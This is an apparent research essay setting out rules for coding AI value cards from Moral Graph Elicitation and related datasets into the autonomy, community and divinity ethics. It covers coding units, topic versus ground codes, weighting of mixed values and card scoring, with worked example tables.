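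Crowd-elicited value statements can be very hard to code because the reason behind them is missing. Klingefjord and colleagues quote six, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and question whether all are values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, similarly object that the statement about fun gives a model no consistent guidance. Someone might oppose advice from an AI because people should make up their own minds, or because giving advice is the job of parents and pastors. Votes do not reveal the reason, since people can support the same statement for different reasons. The clearest of the six is a demand that AI correct historical injustices, which is at least recognisably about fairness.

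Klingefjord and colleagues chose these six to criticise a rival method, so the six are probably worse than the average CCAI statement. The organisers also supplied some of the comments on the platform themselves, as "seeds" to start the discussion.

Klingefjord and colleagues ran two control studies on the same platform, each with 300 Americans, that allow a better comparison. One repeated the CCAI exercise. The other asked the abortion question from the moral graph trial, and its seeds were the first 25 opening messages that trial participants sent to the chatbot. Both reports are online. A researcher could code the abortion statements and the abortion cards by the same rules. If divinity were common in the statements but rare on the cards, the interview and the merging would be the likely cause. The comparison would be rough, since mostly different people took part and a short comment may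 be too vague to code, but it would need no new participants.

### Later elicitation and the data available

The Institute published an explorer for the moral graph and a data export, and announced open data about the participants and their contributions. The announcement does not specify whether this data includes the full interviews. A coding project should check this first, because the abortion interview contained reasons that nobody could have recovered from the card.

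The Institute also planned a larger graph, with 100 questions and participants from around the world, and estimated that it would need $50,000 to recruit them and run the models. The posts it published up to August 2025 do not announce such a graph. *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, explains that the Institute's next step was to use text generated by language models. The Institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress, while a proposed graph about housing policy in San Francisco still needed funding.

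The training data for the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model from 2024, are also synthetic. A language model follows a chain of prompts to reason about a user's situation and produce attentional policies, such as "FEELINGS of being fully alive and present in the moment". This could be a line on a value card, but no participant said it. Coding these lines would show which ethics a language model expresses most often when it writes in this format, which could be a helpful baseline. If the synthetic lines were overwhelmingly about autonomy, some of the autonomy on the human cards might also come from the model that wrote those cards.

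Edelman and colleagues describe the 2024 trial again and report no new elicitation. They leave open whether the method can capture collective values in larger and more diverse populations. They also want models of value to represent social roles and shared norms better than preferences do, which would help with the ethic of community. But their example from the trial shows a shift away from shared norms. People who first wanted ChatGPT to answer a girl considering an abortion by citing the Bible against it ended up attending to experienced mentors and to her "personal relationship with faith and conscience".

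OpenAI's CoVal dataset may be more suitable than any of these for coding moral reasons. It pairs prompts on value-sensitive subjects with rubrics, written by participants, that describe what a model should do and avoid in that case. In an exercise based on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asked participants to rank four answers to each prompt, explain their choices, score some existing rubrics and write their own. The published files include the participants' explanations, according to *Public input on model behavior*, OpenAI's summary of the dataset.

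A rationale is a reason in the participant's own words, which is close to the unit of analysis in Jensen's coding manual. The rubrics are more like value cards, since they state what a model should do and may leave out why. Some rationales will be too vague to code, because no interviewer was there to ask what the participant meant, and others will concern clarity or length and have no moral content. Still, a project testing the three categories on public input about AI could reasonably start with these rationales.

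Two other projects use language models to describe individual people. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), researchers observe participants in role-playing games that contain moral dilemmas about privacy, and hold a focus group with them. A language model then helps write a narrative "moral profile" of each person. To test the profile, the participant decides new dilemmas, and the profile is revised if the decisions do not fit it. A narrative should give a coder more context than a card does, although here too a model has written part of the text.

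In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model used people's casual conversations to infer their scores on the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The output is a chart, so there is little to code, but participants also compared it blind with a chart based on their own survey answers, and 75% thought the survey chart represented them better. The model did badly on values that had never come up in conversation. Participants in the moral graph trial approved their cards at much higher rates, but they were accepting or rejecting a single text. A blind choice between GPT-4's card and a summary in their own words would have been a harder test.

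Outside the United States, there is much more data on preferences than on the reasons for them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. It also reports that existing methods of collecting preferences miss much of this variation because the answers people choose between are too similar. Moral Graph Elicitation may have a related problem, since one model writes all the cards and stories. A preference for one answer over another does not show which ethic lies behind it, so preference data cannot replace a moral graph from another country.

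## Rules for coding a short card

Jensen's manual is for coding the reasons people give for a moral judgment, but a value card mostly lists things to notice. For example, the line "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" on the "Religious Adherence" card mentions religion but doesn't give a reason for a moral judgment.

Klingefjord and colleagues exclude policies that are merely useful, so every line on a card should rest on something like one of Shweder's terminal goods, but the card has no place to record which one. Edelman and colleagues still describe values as attentional policies, so graphs made with the current method would have the same gap.

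A coding project therefore has to adapt the manual. *Euromanifesto Coding Instructions* (Wüst and Volkens, 2003) did this for party manifestos in 15 EU countries. It took most of its rules from an existing handbook so that the results would be comparable with an older project's. *Moral Reasoning about Aggressive Behavior in Relation to Type of Aggression* analysed open-ended answers from South Korean pupils. It used five categories of reasons that resembled those of an earlier scheme and added others, such as "peer relationships", for answers that did not fit.

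For value cards, it seems better to keep Jensen's definitions and change only the rules for applying them. For example, a new category for good reasoning would cover some cards that now fit no category, but it would make the results harder to compare with the interview studies.

The 44 subcodes are too many to report for a graph of 85 cards. *The semi-automatic classification of an open-ended question on panel survey motivation* also adapted an existing scheme, and it merged categories that had fewer than 40 answers. The published cards have three or four lines each, so the American graph probably has at most about 340 lines, enough for eight categories of 40 lines. Coders can still use the subcodes to check their choice of ethic, but the results should cover only the three ethics.

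### The unit

A coder could assign an ethic to a whole card, to each attentional policy, or to each reason in the interview behind the card.

Coding the whole card is quick, and it fits Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of a value as a set of policies that people often use together. But it requires one decision even when the card's lines fit different ethics, and it doesn't record how much of the card supported that decision.

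The interview matches Jensen's method most closely and is the best unit for studying what participants think. But it works poorly for studying the graph, because participants compared cards, not interviews, and one card often represents several people.

For a graph, the single attentional policy is the best compromise as the coding unit. Manifesto coders must identify the units in a text before they can classify them, and *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) has to explain how. Value cards are already divided into lines, so two coders will at least count the same number of units.

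However, a line can be hard to understand alone. Long and Eveland's *Morality in Lyrics Codebook* addresses a similar problem in song lyrics. Its coders judge one keyword at a time, but they read up to 15 words on either side to work out what it means, without coding the rest of the passage. A coder of value cards can likewise read the whole card and then code each line separately. The title and instruction can help clarify a word, but they should not receive codes of their own, since the chatbot generated them as a summary.

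### Topic or ground

A coder can classify a line by its topic, meaning what it mentions, or by its ground, meaning why that thing matters.

The Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025) is an example of coding by topic. Coders put each sentence of a manifesto into one category, and some categories depend on whether a mention is favourable or negative. A British party that speaks well of former colonies gets the same code whether it hopes for trade or feels it owes them something.

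Long and Eveland mostly have coders judge words by their meaning in context, but they also set some fixed topic rules. Their categories are the five "moral foundations" of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. References to God count as authority, even in an exclamation like "God damn!", and "dirty" counts as purity even when the singer does not mean it literally. Rules like these are easy to apply consistently, but coders who agree can still be wrong about what the singer meant, since someone who swears is not appealing to God's authority.

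Coding by ground is closer to Jensen's manual, but it will leave many lines without a code because the card doesn't include the reason. Coders may also be tempted to supply a reason themselves. Long and Eveland warn their coders not to infer too much that isn't explicitly there, and this warning matters even more when coders are looking for a reason that the card may not contain.

A project should therefore record both the topic code and the ground code, and use the ground code as its main result. The suspicion is that the moral graph ranks one kind of moral concern above others, and counting religious words cannot test that. The topic code takes little extra time to record and shows which lines mention religion or family without explaining why they matter.

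### Whose value counts

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values they would use in responding to the question, although a language model would eventually use those values to advise somebody else. A card can therefore involve the values of two people, the participant who wrote it and the user who receives the advice.

Whether a coder goes by the user's reasons or the participant's usually makes no difference, but it matters when a card refers to the user's own standards, as "Religious Adherence" does. The user may follow their beliefs for the sake of God (divinity), while the participant may simply want people to live by their own convictions (autonomy).

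Under Jensen's manual, coders classify the reasons of the person who makes the judgment, so the participant's value should count. The card may not show that value, but the coder should not substitute the user's value for it. Coders can flag every line that defers to the user's standards. The researcher can then recalculate the results with all flagged lines coded as autonomy and check whether the conclusion changes.

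### Separating the service role from the value

Many instructions on the cards begin with "ChatGPT should", followed by something the model should do for the user. Jensen's autonomy subcodes include the well-being and interests of another individual. A coder who takes the phrase "ChatGPT should help the user" literally could therefore put almost any card under autonomy, including one about obeying God or caring for one's parents.

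This would be a mistake, because the phrase comes from the set-up of the study and doesn't distinguish one card from another. A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, and the researchers asked how it should respond to that person. Someone could also argue that an assistant has a duty to be helpful, which would favour coding the same cards as community.

What people want from someone also depends on that person's role, as the title of a post on the forum LessWrong suggests: *most people would prefer a compliant assistant, but a cofounder with integrity*. The post argues that the usual vocabulary of alignment obscures the difference between compliance and integrity because it focuses on methods such as fine-tuning rather than on what a model is aligned to. Coders of value cards similarly need to consider what the assistance is for, not only the assistant's role.

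The coder removes ChatGPT's service role and codes what remains. "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs" becomes "people adhere to their religious beliefs". The coder then asks what is good about that. A line that becomes "people do their duty to their parents" belongs to community, even though ChatGPT would be helping an individual.

Real autonomy values are still coded as autonomy after this step. For example, the wish for ChatGPT to encourage the girl to make her own choice becomes "people make their own choices", which is clearly autonomy.

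The format of the lines also causes coders to overcount autonomy, though this is a smaller problem. Lines begin with a word in capitals, often a general one like "FEELINGS", "MOMENTS" or "OPPORTUNITIES", which indicates what sort of thing to look for. A coder who treats every "FEELINGS" line as a concern for someone's psychological well-being will find too much autonomy. Coders should ignore these general words, but not opening words with moral content of their own, such as "HUMILITY".

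### One label or several

The Manifesto Research Group allows one category per sentence. This keeps the counting simple, but a sentence that expresses two concerns is coded for only one. In *How Do Health Professionals Maintain Compassion Over Time?*, two coders could put each of 151 short answers into as many categories as applied. This keeps all the content, but an answer with three labels counts three times.

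Beißert and Mulvey (2022), in *Inclusion of Refugee Peers*, used a good compromise for answers that fit more than one code. They asked 100 adolescents in Germany how likely they would be to invite a German classmate or a Syrian refugee to play video games, and why. Coders could give each answer up to three codes. A single code counted as 1, two as 0.5 each, and three as 0.33 each, so every answer had about the same total weight.

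The same weights would work for the lines of a card. But a coder should use two ethics only when the line expresses two concerns, as in the invented line "CHOICES that are the user's own and keep the family together". A coder who can't decide between autonomy and community should not give half to each, because that would record the coder's doubt as a clear mixture in the line.

### "None" and "too little information"

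A line without an ethic should get one of two codes. The code is "none" if the line is clear but contains no moral concern that fits any of the three ethics, as with a line about separating facts from speculation. The code is "too little information" if the line expresses a moral concern without enough detail to show which ethic it belongs to. Jensen excludes the same kind of vagueness from interviews by requiring that a reason be sufficiently elaborate.

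Long and Eveland code a word as zero if it expresses none of the foundations. They tell coders to give the same code to a word that could apply to most or all of them, since it probably doesn't express any. That is reasonable for song lyrics, where a word like "fair" may only mean that someone is pretty. But a value card should not contain policies that are merely useful, so a line that fits all three ethics probably has a moral ground that the card doesn't state.

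Secular coders may overlook divinity, as many of Rozin and colleagues' American students did, and enter "none" by mistake. Coders should therefore consider each of the three definitions before they enter "none", and write a short explanation.

Some projects remove unclear texts first. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI used language-model classifiers to remove items from the public's rubrics if they were ambiguous, contradictory or largely irrelevant to the prompt, which left about 15,000 items. This makes sense for a dataset meant to guide a model, but it could distort a comparison of the ethics. If religious participants' reasons are lost more often when cards are written, their cards will have more unclear lines, and deleting these lines would make divinity look rarer than it was. The researcher should keep unclear lines and report how many there are.

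### Scoring a card

The score of a card is the share of its codable lines that belongs to each ethic:

**Share of an ethic = total weight of that ethic ÷ number of codable lines**

**Uncodable share = number of uncodable lines ÷ number of all lines**

Each codable line has a total weight of 1, which goes to one ethic or is divided among several. Lines coded "none" or "too little information" are uncodable, and the researcher should also report these two codes separately.

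Suppose a card has four lines. Two are about autonomy, one is half autonomy and half community, and one has too little information to code. Among the three codable lines, the autonomy share is 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%, and the community share is 17%. The uncodable share is one line out of four, or 25%.

Dividing by the number of codable lines prevents a vague card from scoring low on all three ethics. But one clear line can then determine the whole score, so the share of uncodable lines should always appear next to it. Uncodable answers are easily left out of an analysis. Beißert and Mulvey put 56 of 538 coded reasons, about 10%, under "Other" and then compared only the four most common categories.

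The researcher can also calculate how much the unclear lines could change the result. If the unclear line in the example was about autonomy, the autonomy share would be 3.5 ÷ 4, or 88%. If it was about something else, the share would be 2.5 ÷ 4, or 63%. The card is mostly about autonomy either way. This calculation leaves out lines coded "none" because the coder has decided that they express no ethic.

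A card without any codable lines has no score, which is different from a score of zero. When researchers average the scores over a whole graph, they should leave out such cards and report how many they left out.

### Three examples under two rules

The table applies the topic rule and the ground rule to two cards and one separate criterion that Klingefjord and colleagues published. The service role is removed from each, and the codes are illustrative.

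| Line | Topic rule | Ground rule |
|---|---|---|
| **"Religious Adherence"** | | |
| Situations in which the user's religious beliefs guide decisions | Divinity | Too little information |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles | Divinity | Divinity |
| Actions that fit the user's religious beliefs | Divinity | Too little information |
| Consequences of not following religious beliefs | Divinity | Too little information |
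| **"Epistemic Humility"** | | |
| Doubts about a claim because of the limits of one's methods | None | None |
| Humility from acknowledging the boundaries of one's understanding | Divinity | Too little information |
| Clarity from separating facts and speculation | None | None |
| Purpose felt when refining beliefs in light of counter-evidence | None | Too little information |
| **The life-experience criterion** | | |
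| Finding people with more wisdom and life experience who can help one get perspective | Community | Autonomy |

"Religious Adherence" scores 100% divinity under both rules, but on very different amounts of evidence. All four lines mention religion, so the topic rule leaves nothing uncodable. Under the ground rule, only the line about blessing contains a reason, since a blessing normally comes from God. The other 75% is uncodable, so the true share of divinity could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. The line about consequences, for example, is uncodable because someone who abandons their beliefs might feel guilty, lose their place in the congregation or face God's judgment, and each would put the line under a different ethic.

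Two of the lines are also explicitly about deferring to the user's beliefs. If the researcher counts these as respect for individual conviction, the card becomes 67% autonomy and 33% divinity. The researcher cannot tell from the card alone which reading is right.

"Epistemic Humility" may not express any of the three ethics. It is written in the first person and is about how to form and state beliefs. It doesn't mention anyone a careless claim might mislead, or any group or god to whom the speaker owes the truth, so the ground rule gives it no score. The topic rule makes it 100% divinity solely because of the word "humility," which often names a religious virtue. A coder who instead saw the card as about honesty, and followed Long and Eveland's rule that "honest" nearly always means fairness, would put it under autonomy, but neither classification is convincing.

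The two rules lead to opposite answers for the life-experience criterion. Klingefjord and colleagues list it as a more precise version of "Authority, Tradition", next to the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader". Respect for wiser people is a typical community topic, but these people matter here because they can help the person get perspective. They advise her and have no stated right to decide for her, so this reason is closer to autonomy. This coding is less certain than the table suggests, because a stricter coder could ask what the perspective is for and choose "too little information". A companion criterion, about seeing one's life through the eyes of someone older, gives no reason, so the stricter code would clearly be right there.

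Researchers can code six of the nine lines with the topic rule but only two with the ground rule. These examples are harder than average, but researchers should still expect the ground rule to leave many lines uncodable. They should try both rules on a small sample before coding the whole graph. If hardly any lines include a ground, they need the interviews or have to present the results as a study of topics.

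Coders will also need practice. Volkens's handbook includes a reliability test for training them. The American graph has only 85 cards, so using many for training would be wasteful. Coders could instead practice on synthetic attentional policies like those in the WiseLLama data.

### Code sheet

The card's rank and votes are hidden from the coder, who reads the whole card once and then codes each attentional policy separately. The coder uses the title and instruction only to understand unclear words.

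**For each line:**

1. Remove the service role ("ChatGPT should help the user", "Can I help the person") and general opening words such as "FEELINGS" or "MOMENTS".
2. Write down the topic code: the ethic that the subject of the line suggests, or "none".
3. Ask why the thing in the line matters. Use only reasons that the card states.
4. Choose a ground code from the table. For an ethic, also name the subcode in Jensen's manual that fits best. If subcodes from different ethics fit equally well, choose "too little information".
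5. Use two ethics only if the line expresses two concerns, and give each a weight of 0.5. For three, use 0.33 each.
6. Flag the line if it defers to the user's own beliefs or standards.

| Ground code | Use it when the line matters because of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | an individual's choice, rights, interests or well-being, or fairness between individuals | People make their own choices |
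| Community | a duty to others, or the customs, interests or welfare of a group | People keep their promises to their family for its sake (invented) |
| Divinity | God, scripture, the soul, or spiritual purity | People treat life as holy (invented) |
| None | nothing that fits the three ethics; explain why in a few words | People separate facts from speculation |
| Too little information | a moral concern whose ethic the card does not show | People face the consequences of not following their beliefs |

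**For each card:**

1. Divide the total weight of each ethic by the number of codable lines.
2. Report the shares of "none" and "too little information" next to the result.
3. If no line is codable, write "no score".
4. Name a main ethic only if at least two lines are codable and one ethic has more than half of the weight.
5. Repeat the calculation with the topic codes, and again with all flagged lines under autonomy. Report any card whose main ethic changes.

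## Values that fit more than one category

Some values are easy to code because people usually hold them for one kind of reason. Freedom of speech, for example, usually belongs to autonomy, and keeping the Sabbath to divinity. Care, authenticity, conscience and humility are harder to code because they are straddling values, which can belong to more than one ethic depending on why a person holds them.

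The table gives an invented reason for placing each of them under each ethic.

| Value | Autonomy | Community | Divinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | This person is suffering and needs help | Children owe it to their parents | God commands people to love their neighbour |
| Authenticity | People should express who they are | A group needs members who mean what they say | People should live as God made them |
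| Conscience | People should act on their own sense of right and wrong | A shared sense of right and wrong holds a society together | God speaks through it |
| Humility | Others should have room to reach their own view | Nobody should place themselves above their elders | People are small before God |

Jensen's manual already settles many of these cases, though not always in the way the names of the ethics suggest.

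### Care

The code for care depends on who benefits and why, because the manual separates the well-being of individuals (autonomy) from the well-being of groups and duties to others (community). For example, a nurse who comforts a frightened patient to ease his fear has an autonomy reason, while a son who visits his mother in hospital because he sees it as a son's duty has a community reason.

The ethic of autonomy covers the nurse's reason because her reason concerns the patient as an individual with needs, whatever his position in a family or society. "Autonomy" is an odd name for this, since she isn't thinking about his independence.

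In the Presbyterian interviews, care appeared under both autonomy and community. One mainline child wanted to give panhandlers food and water so that they could live longer, an autonomy reason because it concerns the physical well-being of individuals. Only two community reasons were common among the children, and one was the mental well-being of a group. Jensen and McKenzie connect this finding with other research on how young children care for people. Measuring how much these children talked about care would require adding up subcodes from both ethics.

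Short summaries of the theory can divide autonomy from community differently than Jensen's manual does. The textbook page *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* lists relationships and interdependence under the ethic of community. A coder who had read only that definition would probably put comforting a friend under community, while a coder using the manual would put it under autonomy. Coders therefore need the subcodes as well as a paragraph on each ethic.

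The psychologist Carol Gilligan's work raises a deeper objection. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she argued that Kohlberg had overlooked a way of thinking in which moral problems arise from conflicting responsibilities to particular people rather than from competing rights. She heard it more often from women. In one of her studies, of 29 women deciding whether to have an abortion, many talked about whom the decision would hurt. In the most mature form of care Gilligan described, a woman includes herself among the people she must not hurt.

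Jensen's manual would divide such an interview, putting the woman's own well-being and her partner's under autonomy and her duty as a daughter under community. Gilligan could reply that this division loses what the woman meant, because she sees herself as someone in a relationship with these particular people, not as a separate individual or the holder of a position. This is a reasonable objection to Shweder's theory, which has no separate account of such a person. It matters less for counting, because a researcher who has recorded the subcodes can recombine the parts.

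Research by the psychologist Joan Miller suggests a good reason to keep the division. In 1990, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood asked Hindu Indians and Americans about people who failed to help someone in need. The Indians generally saw this as a moral failure, even when the need was minor or the person was a stranger. The Americans tended to see it that way only when a life was in danger or when parents neglected a fairly serious need of their child. Otherwise they thought helping was a personal decision. In a 1998 study by Miller and Bersoff, Americans also thought people had less responsibility to help someone they disliked, while Indians generally did not.

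Miller concluded that caring for others is more an individual choice in American culture and more a duty in Hindu India. In Jensen's terms, the American version is closer to autonomy and the Indian version to community. A single category for care would hide this difference, and a moral graph built in one country might miss it.

Concern for an individual's well-being is enough to code a value card as autonomy. The invented line "MOMENTS when a frightened friend needs comfort" therefore fits autonomy without further explanation. "WAYS to repay what one's parents have given" belongs to community because it describes a duty. "CARE for one's family" could refer to the needs of each member, the harmony of the household or a duty to relatives, so it gives too little information to code.

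Care can also be a means to another goal. The manual has subcodes called "Means to autonomy goal" and "Means to community goal", so the coder should look for the final goal. For example, if a healthy family environment matters because it helps a child flourish, the value belongs to autonomy, even though it mentions the family. If the goal is a harmonious family, the value belongs to community.

### Authenticity and conscience

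Authenticity may fit both autonomy and divinity. Jensen lists self-expression as an autonomy virtue, along with self-esteem and independence. But people often describe being authentic as listening to an inner voice, which is also how they describe conscience, and the manual divides conscience between autonomy and divinity.

The philosopher Charles Taylor explains in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) how these ideas came to resemble each other. Augustine looked inward to find God. Eighteenth-century philosophers valued an inner moral sense because it told people what was right. Later, under the influence of Rousseau and Herder, people came to value being in touch with themselves for its own sake, and to believe that each person had their own way of being human to discover. People therefore looked inward as part of a religious life long before they did so to express themselves.

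Taylor also separates the manner of authenticity from its content. The manner is always personal, because people have to find their own way of living. The content can be something larger than the self, such as the needs of other people, the duties of a citizen or the call of God, and Taylor thinks that authenticity becomes trivial without some content of this kind. A statement such as "being true to myself" describes the manner, so a coder may not be able to tell from it what the person lives for.

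The card "Embodied Authenticity", from Klingefjord and colleagues, is a good test of the distinction, although their definition of a value comes from an earlier essay by Taylor about how people choose, not about authenticity. The card's instruction is to speak and act in line with one's authentic self, even when this is hard. The table codes the card's four lines both ways, as an illustration, and then gives the code that the wording best supports.

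| Line | As self-expression (autonomy) | As God-given conscience (divinity) | Ground code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensations that show whether I fully endorse what I'm saying | My own endorsement is what counts | My unease is a warning from God | Autonomy |
| Moments when words resonate in my body or clash with my inner sense of truth | The truth is my own | God gave me this sense of truth | Too little information |
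| Opportunities to speak from the heart, even when it feels risky | I should express myself | I should bear witness to my faith | Autonomy |
| A sense of settledness when my words and actions align with my truth | I am at one with myself | I have the peace that comes from obeying God | Autonomy |

The coder would code the card as 100% autonomy if they knew its author meant self-expression, and as 100% divinity if they knew the author meant a God-given conscience. The wording favours autonomy because "my truth" and "fully endorse" make the speaker's own agreement the standard, and nothing on the card mentions God. All three codable lines go to autonomy, which would still have 75% if the remaining line was about divinity.

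A stricter coder might treat speaking from the heart as only a way of speaking and code the third line as "too little information". Autonomy would still be the main ethic, but only two lines would support it.

"Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning card in the religious branch of the graph, is harder to code because it appeals to the user's personal conscience. The word "personal" indicates whose conscience it is, but not where it comes from. The title is also ambiguous, because "faith-anchored" suggests divinity and "personal growth" suggests autonomy.

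In the twentieth century, Catholics drew on Thomas Aquinas's theology to argue that people must never hand over their conscience to an authority in church or state. Human rights advocates at Amnesty International then adopted this theology of conscience. The same appeal to conscience can defend an individual's rights and express obedience to God, so history doesn't settle whether to code it under autonomy or divinity.

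An interviewer can find out whether an appeal to conscience belongs under autonomy or divinity by asking what conscience is. One Finnish teenager from a conservative Lutheran movement called it "something like God's voice inside", clearly a divinity reason. Without such an answer, coders shouldn't assume that a believer means a God-given conscience. In the Presbyterian study, the autonomy subcode for conscience made up 8.1% of one group's reasons on one type of issue. God-given conscience was not among the common reasons in any group that Jensen and McKenzie interviewed, including the evangelicals.

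A line that mentions only "personal conscience" should therefore get the code "too little information", not half a point for each ethic.

### Humility

Jensen lists humility as a divinity virtue, along with awe and faithfulness. But coding every mention of humility as divinity would miscode "Epistemic Humility" in the same way as the topic rule.

A keyword rule can also miss a value when the wording changes. "Epistemic Humility" has a line about the humility that comes from acknowledging the boundaries of one's understanding. "Honest Exchange", another card that Klingefjord and colleagues print, has a line about opportunities to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge or perspective. The two lines mean nearly the same thing, but the rule would put the first under divinity and give the second no code.

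The context check in Long and Eveland's codebook would probably remove the false match on "Epistemic Humility". But coders would miss the line on "Honest Exchange", because they would see only passages that contain a keyword.

The rule also works poorly for loyalty. Jensen lists loyalty to a group as a community virtue, and the rule would count "loyalty" on the "Religious Adherence" card towards community, although the line is about loyalty to religious principles and doesn't mention a congregation.

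The manual doesn't assign every virtue to a fixed ethic. It has separate subcodes for autonomy-oriented and community-oriented virtues, and both were common in at least one group of Presbyterians. Community-oriented virtues made up as much as 14.8% of a group's reasons, and autonomy-oriented virtues up to 5.6%. Jensen's examples help coders recognise what a religious virtue often looks like, but they still have to ask what the virtue is for.

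To code humility, the coder should ask whom or what the person is humble before. Bowing to God's judgment is a divinity reason, and deferring to one's elders is a community reason. The last line of "Honest Exchange" is about creating openings for a conversation partner to share what they know. This suggests respect for another individual, so autonomy is the most plausible ethic, but the aim could also be to learn as much as possible. Without a clearer reason, "too little information" is the safer code.

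### When two ethics belong together

Sometimes a person has two reasons for holding a value. In an interview, this is usually no problem, because each reason gets its own code.

Coding is harder when one reason depends on the other. Another Finnish teenager argued that schools should teach religion because it gives the nation a better moral foundation and prevents moral decay. The teenager wants to protect society, which is a community concern, but thinks a good society has to be based on religion. Coding the statement only as community would leave out that belief.

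Hickman and DiBianca Fasoli examine such combinations in *The dynamics of ethical co-occurrence in Hmong and American evangelical families* (2015), a chapter in Jensen's volume. Jensen and McKenzie cite the chapter among studies in which evangelicals, fundamentalist Baptists and Mormons often used community and divinity and seldom used autonomy. We can't tell from these frequencies alone whether people used community and divinity in separate arguments or combined them in one.

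In the traditional religion of the Hmong, an ethnic group from southern China and Southeast Asia, dead ancestors remain part of the family and are also spirits who can protect or harm the living. A duty to an ancestor is therefore a duty to both a relative and a spirit. Asking a Hmong parent whether their reason for a value "really" concerns family or religion could force a choice that makes no sense to them.

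The Hindu concept of dharma similarly combines duty and the sacred. It refers to the order that sustains the world and to the conduct this order requires of each person, which can depend on their social position and stage of life. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna doesn't want to fight his relatives, partly because their deaths would destroy the family and its customs. The god Krishna replies that the soul cannot die and that Arjuna must fight because he is a warrior. This duty comes from Arjuna's position and is also part of a sacred order.

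Under Jensen's manual, a coder would probably put "it is my dharma to look after my parents" under community if the speaker went on to mention the family, and under divinity if they mentioned sin or rebirth. If the speaker said that the family duty and the religious duty are the same thing, the coder should record both. A moral graph from India would also need a separate analysis of indigenous concepts, like the one in the Indian studies by Pandya and colleagues.

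For value cards, a line that clearly joins two ethics should get half a point for each, like a line with two separate concerns. The coder should also note which ethics appear together, because the totals don't show this. For example, divinity could have a 15% share in both an American and an Indian graph, but it might appear mostly with autonomy in the American graph, as the title "Faith-anchored personal growth" suggests, and mostly with community in the Indian one, which would be very different kinds of religious morality.

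### Is autonomy too broad?

One objection to the manual's treatment of care is that most cards may end up under the ethic of autonomy if it includes a hungry stranger's need for food, a woman's right to choose, fair pay and a teenager's self-esteem. A critic could then call the graph individualistic, even though many of its cards are about being kind to someone.

The problem is that autonomy covers concerns that nearly everyone has. The number of subcodes doesn't explain it, since divinity has one more than autonomy. Moral foundations theory, which developed partly from Shweder's work, addresses this by making care and fairness separate categories.

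A defender of the three ethics would say these concerns belong together because they are all about people as individuals. A person's hunger matters whether or not they belong to one's family or share one's religion. That is a good reason to group these concerns, but it doesn't show that they all behave the same way.

Jensen and McKenzie also analysed two groups of autonomy subcodes separately. The first group combined eight subcodes about the well-being and interests of oneself or others, including seeking rewards and avoiding punishment. The second combined rights with fairness and reciprocity. The table gives the mean number of reasons per issue.

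| Type of reason | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomy reasons | 1.34 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| Well-being and interests | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Rights and fairness | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Well-being and interests made up more than half of the autonomy reasons at every age, so the critic is right that the ethic of autonomy often concerns something other than rights. But these reasons became less common with age, while reasons about rights and fairness were most common among adolescents, who used them significantly more than adults did.

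Mainline Protestants also gave more reasons about rights and fairness per public issue (0.48) than per private issue (0.21). The gap was smaller for evangelicals (0.25 and 0.19). Jensen and McKenzie report no such difference between the churches for well-being and interests. If value cards follow the same pattern, asking how ChatGPT should treat other people could increase the number of cards about rights without affecting the number about well-being.

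The subcodes therefore resolve much of the objection, as long as researchers use them in the results. A project should report the share of autonomy and then divide it into welfare (the well-being and interests of individuals) and everything else, such as rights, fairness, choice and self-expression. Even the small American graph should have enough lines for this one extra division. It would also test the original suspicion much more precisely, because many upgrades towards choice and self-expression would suggest that the graph favours individualism, while many towards relieving people's suffering would not.

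The well-being group in the Presbyterian study includes self-interest, so it is not a measure of care for others. A project focused on care would have to separate other people's welfare from the speaker's own.

### How the remedies change the counts

Coders can count a value that fits more than one ethic in several ways. They can choose one ethic for each line, give a line several full labels, divide its weight among the ethics, or put all lines about care in a separate category. These methods can give very different results for the same cards.

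Suppose a small graph has 20 codable lines:

- Eight lines are only about autonomy, and three of these concern another individual's well-being.
- Four lines are only about community, and one of these concerns a group's well-being.
- Two lines are only about divinity.
- Four lines are about care and express both autonomy and community.
- Two lines are about a sacred duty and express both community and divinity.

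The table shows how many lines each method would count, with the percentage of all 20 lines in brackets. The last method splits the two sacred-duty lines equally between community and divinity.

| Method | Autonomy | Community | Divinity | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ethic: care goes to autonomy, sacred duty to community | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) | – |
| One ethic: care goes to community, sacred duty to divinity | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) | – |
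| Several full labels | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) | – |
| Divided weights | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 3 (15%) | – |
| Separate care category | 5 (25%) | 4 (20%) | 3 (15%) | 8 (40%) |

Autonomy has anywhere from 25% to 60% of the lines, although nothing about the cards has changed.

Choosing one ethic is closest to Jensen's manual, which gives each reason a single code. But an interviewer can help a participant separate their reasons, while a line on a card may contain two reasons that the coder can't separate. The result then depends on how coders break ties. In the example, autonomy has twice as many lines as community under one rule and the same number under the other. If a project requires a single ethic, it should publish its rule for ties and show the results under the opposite rule.

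When each line can have several full labels, the percentages add up to 130% because six lines count twice. This is fine for counting the lines that mention community, but it gives lines with two labels too much weight when a researcher compares the ethics.

Dividing the weight into equal halves is arbitrary, since a person might care a lot about a friend's suffering and only a little about their duty to help. Coders can't reliably measure this from a card, so more exact weights would be guesses. Equal weights also hide the difference between one line with two concerns and two lines with one concern each, which is another reason to record the combinations.

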